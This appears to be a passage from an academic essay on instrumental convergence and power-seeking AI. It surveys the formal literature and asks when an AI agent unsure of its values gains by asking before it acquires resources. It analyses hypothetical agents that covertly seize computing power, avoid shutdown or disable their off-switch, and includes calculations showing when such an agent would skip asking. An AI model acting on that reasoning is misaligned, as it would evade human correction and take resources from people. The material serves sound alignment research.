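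The argument needs every hypothesis that a particular agent thinks possible to favour acquiring power, and Bostrom's claim about a "wide range" of goals doesn't establish that. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* proposes calling a strategy convergent if it looks like part of the best policy for at least 90% of a large class of computable utility functions. An agent's few hypotheses could all belong to the other 10%. Arbital gives the example of somebody who treasures a particular oak tree and won't cut it down for wood, even though most other utility functions would favour doing so. Formal work such as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the claim about many goals more precise, but several philosophers doubt that the convergence is so wide.

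### Regions, resources and free lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to find out when an agent would leave part of the world alone. They wanted to answer critics who thought that a powerful AI would ignore people, for instance because there is so much more energy in space.

The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources determine which actions are possible, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. Resources include matter and energy, but also technology and whatever the agent needs before it can reach a distant region. The agent's utility depends on how things stand at the end, and it is a sum with one term per region:

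$$U = \sum_i U_i(s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the final state of region $i$ (here the subscripts number regions instead of hypotheses). The agent picks the feasible plan with the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same in every state. The owner's assistant is indifferent to the rack under all three of its original hypotheses, since only the projects count. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan within a region a "cheap lunch" if it preserves whatever resources it borrows and produces some new ones. For example, building solar panels takes energy, but the panels eventually generate that much energy and then continue to generate more. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no borrowed resources.

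Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region and has a best plan that takes nothing from it, but the resources that plan leaves idle are enough for a cheap lunch there. Adding the lunch doesn't disrupt the rest of the plan or lower the agent's utility, so the expanded plan is also a best plan, and it takes resources from the region. This shows only that the agent may take the resources, because another best plan may leave the region alone.

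If resources from the region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best plan takes something from the region. This remains true if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds $\Delta u$, the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility.

Their "Bit Universe" makes this concrete. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's 1s multiplied by a weight. In a very small example, the agent's own region is 00, with a weight of 1. People live in another region, which is 10, and would like to keep it that way.

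- If the people's region has a weight of 0, the agent burns both of its bits and uses the energy to turn its own region into 11, for a score of 2. Leaving the people alone would give it only 1.
- If the weight is 0.1, the agent does the same. Keeping the people's 1 and burning only their 0 would score 1.1.
- If the weight is 1.5, the agent burns one of its own bits to turn the people's region into 11, for a score of 3.

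The people never get to keep 10. When the agent doesn't care about their region, it uses it up, and when it cares a lot, it improves the region by its own standards. But the Bit Universe allows only utility functions that count 1s. The general model also allows a function that scores the region highest in its present state, and an agent that gave that function enough weight would leave the region alone. An agent would also leave it alone if taking its resources would use up more than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that Earth would be spared for that reason, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. They add that richer supplies in space wouldn't protect Earth, because an agent could take those as well.

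They acknowledge that the theorems are simple and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The model assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do, and that the environment follows what *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls particular rules for how regions and resources evolve. The model is useful because it makes the exceptions explicit, including the one for an agent that cares enough about the region.

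The model has no uncertainty about utility and nobody to ask, but we can extend it to an uncertain agent that can't learn anything more. The theorems still apply to that agent, because an average of utility functions that add up region by region also adds up that way. Under the assistant's 1% hypothesis, the state of the rack makes a difference of about 500. In the average, that shrinks to about 5, which is less than the 20 the rack would add to the project, so the assistant takes the rack. An assistant that can ask should also consider each hypothesis separately, and under the 1% hypothesis a gain of 20 is far too small for the theorem to apply. To show that asking is worthless, we would need the result to hold under each hypothesis, not just for the average.

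### Whether to acquire power, and by what means

"Acquire resources" covers many different actions, although it has appeared in the argument so far as a single one. Omohundro's 2013 post lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources that belong to others. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a much longer list of power-seeking behaviour, including hacking, making backup copies, impersonating people, increasing people's reliance on AI systems and taking control of factories.

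Claims about convergence are usually about broad classes of strategies. Arbital defines a convergent strategy as a class of policies, $X$, that contains the best policy for most goals, though the best policy may differ from goal to goal. The narrower the class, the weaker the case that most goals favour it. "Acquire resources" is a plausible candidate, but "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" isn't. Bostrom likewise thinks we can predict which intermediate aims an agent will pursue, but not the specific actions it will take.

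For a set of value hypotheses, we can write the two kinds of agreement as follows:

$$\text{on the category:}\quad \max_{a \in X} U_i(a) > \max_{a \notin X} U_i(a) \quad \text{for every } i,$$

$$\text{on the act:}\quad U_i(a^*) = \max_a U_i(a) \quad \text{for every } i, \text{ with the same } a^*.$$

Perfect information about its values is worthless to an AI exactly when all its hypotheses about those values recommend the same specific act. If we know only that they all favour acquiring power of some kind, we can't tell how much asking first would be worth.

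Suppose an agent has two value hypotheses and three options:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 (90%) | Hypothesis 2 (10%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy computing power openly | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Seize it covertly | 10 | −30 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both hypotheses favour getting more computing power, so asking whether to get it is worth nothing to the agent. Asking how to get it is more useful. Without an answer, the agent buys the computing power openly, for an expected value of 8. With a reliable answer, it seizes the computing power if hypothesis 1 is right and buys it if hypothesis 2 is right. Its expected value is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, so the answer is worth 1.8.

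All of that 1.8 comes from the chance of learning that covert seizure would be acceptable, because the agent was already going to take the safer option. If the probability of hypothesis 2 falls below 5%, covert seizure has the higher expected utility, and asking is worth 38 times that probability (38 is the difference between 8 and −30). At 2%, asking is worth 0.76. If the delay reduces utility by 1, the agent seizes the computing power without asking, even though it gives a 2% probability to the hypothesis that this is a serious wrong. Disagreement about means therefore gives the agent a reason to ask, but the reason can be too weak to change what it does. Asking for permission to act covertly also tends to spoil the plan by revealing it.

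An agent may not acquire power even if every value hypothesis favours some way of acquiring it. Suppose the rack is already running two jobs, and the assistant has to stop one of them to make room. The owner cares deeply about one job and not at all about the other, but the assistant thinks each is equally likely to be the important one. Stopping the unimportant job would gain 20, and stopping the important one would lose 60. Whichever job she cares about, stopping the other would be better than leaving the rack alone. But given the assistant's uncertainty, stopping either job has an expected utility of −20, so an assistant that can't ask does nothing. If it could get a reliable answer, it would stop the unimportant job and gain 20.

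We also can't always tell which option counts as the power-seeking one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends the idea that power is a convergent goal, but it also proves that no convergent goal ranks every set of options an agent might face. In many situations, we can't predict what agents will do from their tendency to seek power. This may well be true when an assistant has to choose between more computing power and more influence over the company's staff.

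The best means also depends on how strong the agent is. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI that isn't confident of defeating humanity has less motive for conflict, because it has to compare what it expects from fighting with what it expects from cooperating. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades with people only while trade brings in more than taking the resources by force or other means. Clark makes the same kind of comparison for human vetoes: an agent might remove the people who hold the veto, comply with them, influence them or make itself indispensable, depending on what each option would require. A weak agent's hypotheses may all favour honest trade because theft would fail. If the agent becomes more capable, they may no longer agree, or they may all favour something worse.

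### Counting the side effects

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents with those goals would pursue it. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that the amount of power matters. Nearly everybody wants a salary, far fewer people would rob a bank, and very few want to rule the world.

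Omohundro points out that nothing in his chess robot's utility function counts against murder, and he recommends adding prosocial terms to a system's utility function to counter its drives. An agent that learns its value hypotheses from human behaviour should have plenty of evidence that people dislike theft, deception and losing control of their own affairs. When it scores a way of getting resources, it has to count these effects as well as the benefit to the project.

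The premise that more resources lead to a better result is therefore too weak. The argument works only if one particular way of acquiring a particular amount of resources is best under every hypothesis, after counting all its other effects. The agent has to evaluate who loses the resources, whether anybody is deceived, and whether people can later take the resources back.

Small and considerate acts can easily meet this condition. If covert seizure weren't an option in the table, buying the computing power openly would be best under both hypotheses, and the agent could reasonably go ahead without asking. The condition is much harder to meet for an act that takes control away from people, because every hypothesis would have to leave out that loss, count it as good, or count it as smaller than what the agent gains.

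## Theorems on power-seeking, read as claims about the agent's own beliefs

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to prove that different goals lead agents to seek power. Its theorems are about an outside observer who knows an agent's surroundings but not its goal. The same mathematics fits an agent that doesn't know its own goal. If we read the theorems that way and add a chance to ask, we can calculate how much the agent would gain by asking before it gave up the option of being shut down.

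### A decision process with the reward left out

The theorems use Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which agents learn to collect as much reward as possible. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Turner and colleagues leave out the usual reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and study how the best behaviour depends on which one is added. A discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and is close to 1 for a very patient agent.

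In the running example, an agent stands at a junction with three exits and can't come back once it leaves. One exit leads to a permanent shutdown state. The left exit leads to a room with two places, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must leave the other immediately. The right exit leads to a room with two places, and the agent can stay in either or move between them.

Turner and colleagues define two quantities for problems like this. The optimality probability of an action is the chance that some best policy starts with it, if we draw the reward function at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. POWER measures how well the agent could do from a given state $s$, averaged over the reward functions in the distribution:

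$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that the best policy for $R$ collects from $s$ onwards. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front turns the total into a kind of average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

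Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw, because the agent has nothing left to choose. Either place in the right-hand room has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can settle wherever the reward is higher, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. In the left-hand room, the place where the agent can stay has a POWER of $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, which is close to 7/12 for a very patient agent. This is below 2/3 because, if the better reward is in the other place, the agent can collect it only on every second step.

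These figures depend on the distribution. If the distribution contains only a reward function that rewards shutdown and nothing else, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to state that the right-hand room usually has more POWER.

### Swapping the rewards

The theorems on power-seeking compare a reward function with its permutations, which are the functions we get by assigning the same rewards to different states. All the permutations of one reward function make up its orbit. Here, an inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly violate it. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, and ties don't count for either side.

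If a reward function gives a reward of 1 in both places on the left and 0 everywhere else, going left is best. If we swap the rewards of the two rooms, going right becomes best. This works for every reward function that strictly favours going left, because the agent can do anything on the right that it can do on the left, and it has an extra place to stay. Swapping twice restores the original, so two different reward functions that favour the left can't turn into the same one that favours the right. Each orbit therefore contains at least as many reward functions that favour the right as favour the left. The proofs use this idea, which also works for distributions over reward functions because we can permute those in the same way.

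The general result compares two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the futures open to the agent after $a$ contain a relabelled copy of the futures open to it after $b$, then for most distributions $a$ leads to at least as much POWER as $b$ and is at least as likely to be optimal. The claim about POWER requires that $b$ never lead back to the current state, and the claim about optimality requires that the agent be able to reach the states that follow $a$ and $b$ only through those two actions.

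Few realistic environments have such exact symmetry. A further theorem is easier to apply, but it covers only agents that care about average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent cares only about the pattern of states it finally settles into, such as staying in one place or going round a loop. Suppose a set of these final patterns, $D$, contains a relabelled copy of another set, $D'$, and no pattern in either set shares a state with the agent's remaining worthwhile patterns. For most distributions, the agent is then at least as likely to do best by ending up in $D$ as in $D'$.

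The result about shutdown follows from this theorem. If there are at least two states where the agent could stay forever, then for any one of them, most distributions make the agent at least as likely to do best by ending up somewhere else. Designers often represent shutdown as a state with no exits, so Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would tend to avoid it. They add that a robot may still pause in the middle of a room, because it can move on later, which it can't do after shutdown. In the game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, being caught leads to a single "game over" state. By staying alive, the player can reach thousands of other final patterns, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of those functions are unrelated to the game's usual score.

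### Agents that don't choose the best option

Real agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument hardly depends on optimality. In their simplified Pac-Man, the player either goes left and dies or goes right and ends up with a cherry or an apple. The table lists all six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and what three agents would do in each case. The maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility, the minimiser picks the lowest, and the satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

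| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | dies | apple | dies half the time |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | dies | cherry | dies half the time |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | apple | dies half the time |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | cherry | dies half the time |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | dies | survives |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | dies | survives |

The maximiser and the minimiser each survive in four of the six rows. The satisficer is certain to survive in two rows and has an even chance of surviving in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

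Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes, $A$, to another, $B$, if permuting its settings can turn every choice of $A$ into a choice of $B$. For the maximiser, the settings are the utilities. Suppose each setting that leads to $A$ has $n$ different counterparts that lead to $B$, and no two settings share a counterpart. Then, in every orbit, at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$. In the table, $n$ is 2 for the maximiser, because we can swap death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's.

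If $B$ contains $n$ relabelled copies of $A$, the result covers agents that pick better options more often but not always, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and any other procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. A procedure that always chooses death isn't retargetable, and neither is a learning system too weak for its reward to make a difference. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early deep-learning system called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items outside that room would have no effect. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable and therefore to show stronger tendencies. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis, which brings these papers together, the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with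 the amount of power at stake.

The theorem is so general that it also holds for an agent that ignores its utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random. This agent survives two times out of three simply because two of the outcomes involve being alive. The theorem counts settings, so it doesn't distinguish agents that stay alive because survival serves their goals from agents that stay alive because most of the outcomes they might pick require it.

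### Whose uncertainty is it?

In the original theorems, the agent knows its reward function but the observer doesn't. Turner and colleagues describe the distribution over reward functions as our prior beliefs about the agent, which we might need before deploying a system whose exact reward function we don't know. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* likewise uses a randomly generated utility function to represent ignorance about somebody else's goals. But Thorstad restates the theorems using the agent's own credences over reward functions, which leaves the mathematics unchanged.

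Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the agent's posterior, so that each reward function is one of its value hypotheses. POWER then averages what the agent would get by following the best policy for each hypothesis, which it can do only if it knows which hypothesis is right when it chooses. POWER is therefore what a position is worth to an agent that will learn its reward function before making any further choices. Apart from the scaling, it is the $\mathbb{E}[\max]$ term in the value of perfect information. The other term, $\max \mathbb{E}$, is what the same position is worth to an agent that will never learn more about its reward function and must act on the average.

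In the right-hand room, POWER is 2/3 and the mean reward is 1/2, so learning the reward function there is worth 1/6 per step. In the shutdown state, both are 1/2, and learning it is worth nothing because the agent has no choices left.

An agent that will never learn its reward function expects a reward of 1/2 wherever it goes, so it is indifferent between the left-hand room, the right-hand room and shutdown. Although it is extremely uncertain about its goal, it would want power only if it expected to learn more about that goal. The owner's assistant, by contrast, would have taken the server rack even if it expected to learn nothing, because the rack helped with all three projects. An uncertain agent can therefore want power because more resources are better under each hypothesis, or because it expects to learn which hypothesis is right and wants to keep its options open until then.

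The second motive has a theorem of its own. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistance game in which the human announces the true reward function at some random time $t$, and the agent has no other way to learn about it. Until then, the agent should choose its actions to maximise

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i \bar{R}(s_i)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)\big],$$

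where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward function and $s_i$ is the state at step $i$. The left-hand part is the reward that the agent expects to collect while it waits. The right-hand part is the POWER it will have when it finds out what it is supposed to do, discounted for the delay. They compare the agent to an Uber driver without a passenger, who does well to wait somewhere within easy reach of many likely customers.

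The agent should maximise the POWER part if every state has the same mean reward, or if it cares only about its long-run average reward. As the expected announcement moves further into the future, the agent can't do better than maximise the mean reward.

In an intermediate case, the agent can either settle permanently in a state with a mean reward of 0.6 or enter the right-hand room, where every state has a mean reward of 0.5. If it will never learn its reward function, it should settle. If it will learn, it can expect 0.5 per step from the room before the announcement and 2/3 afterwards. It should then choose the room if more than 60% of its discounted future comes after the announcement.

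Seeking POWER in this sense can look a lot like being careful. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli tested the idea in two small grid worlds, comparing an agent that pursued only its stated goal with one that was also penalized for changing its ability to pursue other, randomly chosen goals. They scored both agents as if they learned a new, random reward function after ten steps. In one grid, where the direct route pushes a crate into a corner and the agent can't get it out, the penalized agent did better for 780 of 1,000 reward functions. In the other, where the unwanted side effect is bumping into a person, it did better for only 493, and the researchers weren't sure why the two results differed.

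*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes an agent that has to balance obtaining reward, learning about the reward and preserving its options. But in the announcement game, the agent can't control what it learns or when, and it can't ask. The human can only announce the reward function. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that a real agent might use its POWER to prevent people from correcting it, or might move too far away for them to reach. To see whether an agent should ask before acquiring power, we have to add asking to the model as a possible action.

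### One shutdown outcome and many others

Consider an agent that can reach $n+1$ final outcomes. One is shutdown, and the other $n$ all require the agent to stay on. Under its posterior, the rewards of all $n+1$ outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent will learn every reward later whatever it does, but it must decide now whether to give up the shutdown option permanently, perhaps by disabling its off-switch to get something else done.

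If it shuts down now, it expects 1/2. If it gives up shutdown, it can later choose the best of the $n$ remaining outcomes, and the highest of $n$ draws averages $n/(n+1)$. If it asks for the rewards first, it can choose the best of all $n+1$ outcomes, which averages $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Leaving out any cost of asking, it therefore gains

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2} - \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

| Other outcomes ($n$) | Chance that shutdown is best | Give up shutdown, learn later | Ask first | Gain from asking |
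|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 10/11 | 1/110 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 99/100 | 100/101 | 1/10100 |

We can get the same answer by calculating regret. The agent loses by giving up shutdown only if shutdown turns out to be the best outcome, which has probability $1/(n+1)$. The loss is then the gap between the best outcome and the second best, which averages $1/(n+2)$. As the number of other outcomes grows, a loss becomes less likely and smaller on average.

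When shutdown is one of ten possible outcomes, the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it ought to shut down. Yet it would disable the switch if it would lose just 0.01 in value by asking, because even if shutting down were best, the best of the other nine outcomes would probably be nearly as good.

The theorem about retargetable agents gives a rougher version of this result. If permuting the outcomes doesn't change the agent's posterior, and there are $n$ outcomes besides shutdown, the probability that shutdown is strictly best is at most $1/(n+1)$. Regret is at most 1 here, so a perfect answer is also worth at most $1/(n+1)$. For nine other outcomes, this bound is 0.1, about eleven times the true figure.

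The agent gains from asking first only because it can't undo its choice. If shutdown stays available, the agent can carry on, learn the rewards and then shut down if that turns out to be best. It expects a reward of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ without asking, and asking adds nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to ask before any step that it can later reverse without loss. Economists have studied this effect of irreversibility in much more general settings.

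Asking is worth more if the agent will learn nothing otherwise. Without asking, it expects 1/2 from any outcome it picks, and asking raises this to $(n+1)/(n+2)$. The gain is 1/4 with two active outcomes and almost 1/2 with 99. Most of that gain comes from learning which active outcome to choose. Including shutdown in the question adds the same $1/((n+1)(n+2))$ as before.

### What a symmetric posterior leaves out

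An agent has no reason to ask only if one act is best under every value hypothesis, and the theorems show this only for most. In the example, asking has very little value when there are 99 other outcomes, but an agent that could ask without losing anything would still do so. Under the counting argument, the value of asking can be small, but it stays above zero as long as the choice is irreversible and the agent gives some probability to hypotheses under which shutdown is strictly best.

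Readers can also easily infer too much about a particular agent from "most." Permuting a symmetric posterior leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. A lemma in an appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* shows that an inequality that holds for most distributions must hold for that one. If an agent's posterior isn't symmetric, the theorem describes a set of permuted posteriors, only one of which the agent holds. Thorstad similarly argues that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by permuting its values.

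The same appendix shows that seeking POWER and acting optimally can require different actions. In one small environment with independent, uniform rewards, moving north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and moving northeast leads to 2/3. Yet moving northeast is optimal with a probability of 2/3, because going north is a detour for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues explain that POWER depends on the mean of the optimal values, while optimality probability is more like a comparison of medians. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward, and will learn its reward function only after moving, should still go north. This is the best choice given its posterior, even though an agent that already knew its reward function would usually go northeast.

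Counting hypotheses also ignores how much is at stake under each. In the example, the agent can never lose more than 1 by giving up shutdown. Suppose we keep the nine other outcomes but add a hypothesis, with a probability of 0.1%, that leaving the agent on is worth −100 whatever it does, while shutdown is worth 0. If the agent couldn't ask, it would still give up the shutdown option. But asking would now be worth about 0.109, twelve times as much as before.

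If a symmetric posterior includes the hypothesis that only shutdown is harmless, it must give the same probability to each permutation in which one of the nine active outcomes is harmless and shutdown is as disastrous as the rest. An agent that had observed people for any length of time would hardly find these equally plausible. People's preferences about machines have causes and reasons, and somebody who objects to one outcome often objects to many others on the same grounds.

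Suppose instead that the only thing people care about in the active outcomes is a feature they all share, such as the loss of any way to switch the machine off, and that the agent doesn't know how good or bad people would find it. All $n$ active outcomes then have the same unknown reward, drawn independently of the reward for shutdown. They count as one outcome however many there are, and asking first is worth 1/6. With 99 active outcomes, that is nearly 1,700 times as much as when their rewards were independent. The value of asking thus depends far more on whether the agent believes the active outcomes have independent rewards or a shared one than on how many there are.

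Turner and colleagues also note in a footnote that their counting gives every permutation of a reward function equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. They add in the discussion that AI designers usually try to write down a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. An agent that learns from human behaviour also has evidence about which permutations are plausible, and if it interprets that evidence well, its posterior may be far from symmetric. Whether that gives it more reason to ask depends on the hypotheses that remain. The assistant's three projects are not a random sample of utility functions, but taking the rack is still the better choice under all three.

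The theorems also assume an optimal agent in a finite world whose current state it can always observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise, but stress that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli relax the assumption of optimality, but they don't see how to apply their result to infinite worlds that the agent can only partly observe. Partial observability matters when the theorems are read as claims about the agent's posterior, because an agent that doesn't know its reward function can't observe everything that matters to its decision. The announcement game deals with that problem only when the agent's actions don't affect what it learns.

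An agent can gain POWER without leaving anyone else with less. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they write that they don't yet understand formally if, when or why policies that seek POWER would disempower other agents. An uncertain agent preserves its POWER when it leaves a crate where it can still move it, and also when it disables its off-switch. To decide whether it should ask first, it would need to know how each action affects the people around it, which its own POWER doesn't measure.

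## Objections that goals do not converge on power

Several philosophers doubt that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. They mostly ask how likely a machine with unknown goals is to grab resources. The question is different for an agent uncertain of its values, because its actions depend on the hypotheses in its own posterior. An objection gives this agent a reason to ask first only if it identifies a hypothesis that has positive probability in that posterior and under which acquiring power is worse than an alternative. If someone showed that only 10% of possible machines seek power, instead of 90%, the owner's assistant would still see only benefits in taking the server rack.

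### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown to us. A desire function gives a score to every way the world could turn out, and Gallow draws these scores at random under three conditions. Every outcome has the same expected score, each score is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and the scores are independent of one another. He then asks which choices Sia would make if it were rational.

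In a one-off choice between two acts, the probability that Sia prefers the first is exactly the same as the probability that it prefers the second, whatever the acts are. Differences appear once there are three or more. An act's expected utility averages the scores of its possible outcomes, and an average of several unrelated scores tends to land near the middle. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

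$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of outcome $W$ if Sia performs act $A$. This is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and about 0.71 for an even gamble between two. An act that leaves less to chance is therefore more likely to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration, three acts that differ in this way have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen.

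He finds two more biases when Sia makes several choices in a row. Suppose that before choosing between prizes $a$ and $b$, Sia can either keep its desires or change them to ones that would make it pick $a$. If it keeps them, it gets whichever prize it now prefers, so it will keep them more often than not (two times out of three, if all the scores come from the same distribution). By similar reasoning, Sia will usually pass up a prize today to wait for one of many later prizes, so it also favours choices that lead to further choices.

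Of the five aims on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds support only for keeping one's goals, and no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, better technology or more resources. He argues that a bias towards having further choices does not imply a bias towards survival, and gives a counterexample. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things equal, random desires favour playing the first round, because playing leads to most of the later choices.

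The third condition is the weak point. Gallow's model treats finding the enzymes with the extra rack and finding them without it as two outcomes with unrelated scores. An agent that wants enzymes will normally score both outcomes highly, and score finding them sooner higher still. Treating the scores as unrelated is therefore a strong assumption about goals, although Gallow presents it as a way of assuming very little. He keeps the outcomes separate because an agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might hate to stop to collect resources, and he thinks we shouldn't rule this out in advance. The one-off decisions also leave out the main benefit of resources, which is improving what an agent can do later.

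If the assistant's posterior looked like Gallow's distribution, it would have a strong reason to ask. He proves that when the outcomes include which act the agent chose, each of $n$ acts has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$ of being the best, so no act can be best under every hypothesis. For two acts with certain outcomes, whose scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, acting at once is worth 0 and acting on a perfect answer is worth about 0.56.

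An assistant would have this posterior if it knew nothing about what people want. Once it reads the owner's note, it knows that she prefers finished projects to unfinished ones, and probably early results to late ones. This evidence links the scores that Gallow treats separately. It can also remove the assistant's reason to ask about the rack, even though the assistant now understands the owner better. Gallow's result makes it less likely that a randomly assembled machine would seek resources, but it doesn't show which hypotheses remain after a machine has studied people.

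### When every utility function agrees

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends a modest version of convergence. His agents move through decision trees, which are sequences of choices and chance events that end in one of a fixed set of outcomes. At each point in a tree, the agent has a set of lotteries it can choose from, which are probability distributions over the outcomes. Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random in a way that favours no outcome over another, rules out no region of possible utility functions, and almost never gives every outcome the same score.

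Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. The claim that an agent has no reason to ask requires something close to absolute convergence, because strict convergence could hold even if 49% of an agent's hypotheses favoured not acquiring power.

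There is one kind of power for which he proves absolute convergence. It applies when one position extends the agent's reach in every direction, so that all the lotteries available from the weaker position lie strictly inside the set available from the stronger one. Suppose exactly one of the owner's three projects will succeed. On the present machines, the assistant can give any project it picks a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others. With the rack, it can raise the 60% to 90%, leaving 5% for each of the others. If $M$ is the utility of the best outcome and $m$ is the average utility of all three, the rack adds

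$$0.45\,(M - m).$$

This is positive for every utility function unless it assigns all three outcomes the same value. So if the assistant will learn which project matters before it starts work, it has no reason to ask before taking the rack.

The proof depends on what counts as an outcome, and here outcomes are defined only by the projects. Suppose we split each outcome in two, according to whether the assistant took the rack without permission. Once it has taken the rack, it can no longer bring about any outcome in which it left the rack alone. Neither position's set of lotteries then contains the other's, so the theorem doesn't apply. Tarsney points out that nearly every real choice closes off something, so real options will rarely, if ever, satisfy his condition exactly. He also thinks that no goal would be absolutely convergent if agents could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to particular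 kinds of action, such as seeking power.

He suggests that strict convergence may survive such aversions. Somebody who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power-seeking than an attraction to it, so the two possibilities cancel out in the prediction, but they still matter to an agent that can ask. Suppose taking the rack adds 20 to the project. The assistant gives a 10% probability to the owner disliking such initiative so much that it takes away 100, and a 10% probability to her liking it so much that it adds 100. On average the rack is still worth 20, so the assistant would take it if it couldn't ask. But in one case in ten, taking the rack would leave her 80 worse off, so a perfect answer is worth 8. An assistant whose hypotheses covered only finished projects would also take the rack, but it would have no reason to ask first.

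### Power that suits some goals better than others

Agents with different goals may want different kinds of power, even if they neither like nor dislike power itself. In a simplified version of Tarsney's example with four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other position lets it give one outcome a probability of one half, leaving each of the others with one sixth.

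Tarsney proves that no convergent ranking can cover every pair of positions by comparing two kinds of agent. One is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, and prefers a position that lets it rule out the bad outcome. The other is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, and prefers a position that makes the good outcome more likely. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each kind of agent is, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of agents' goals.

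The example becomes a case of value uncertainty if an agent thinks the right utility function is equally likely to be of either sort and will learn the scores of the individual outcomes only after it has picked a position. The last row adds absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty.

| Position | Easy to please (50%) | Hard to please (50%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
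| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Boost one outcome | 5/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Absolute power | 1 | 1 | 1 |

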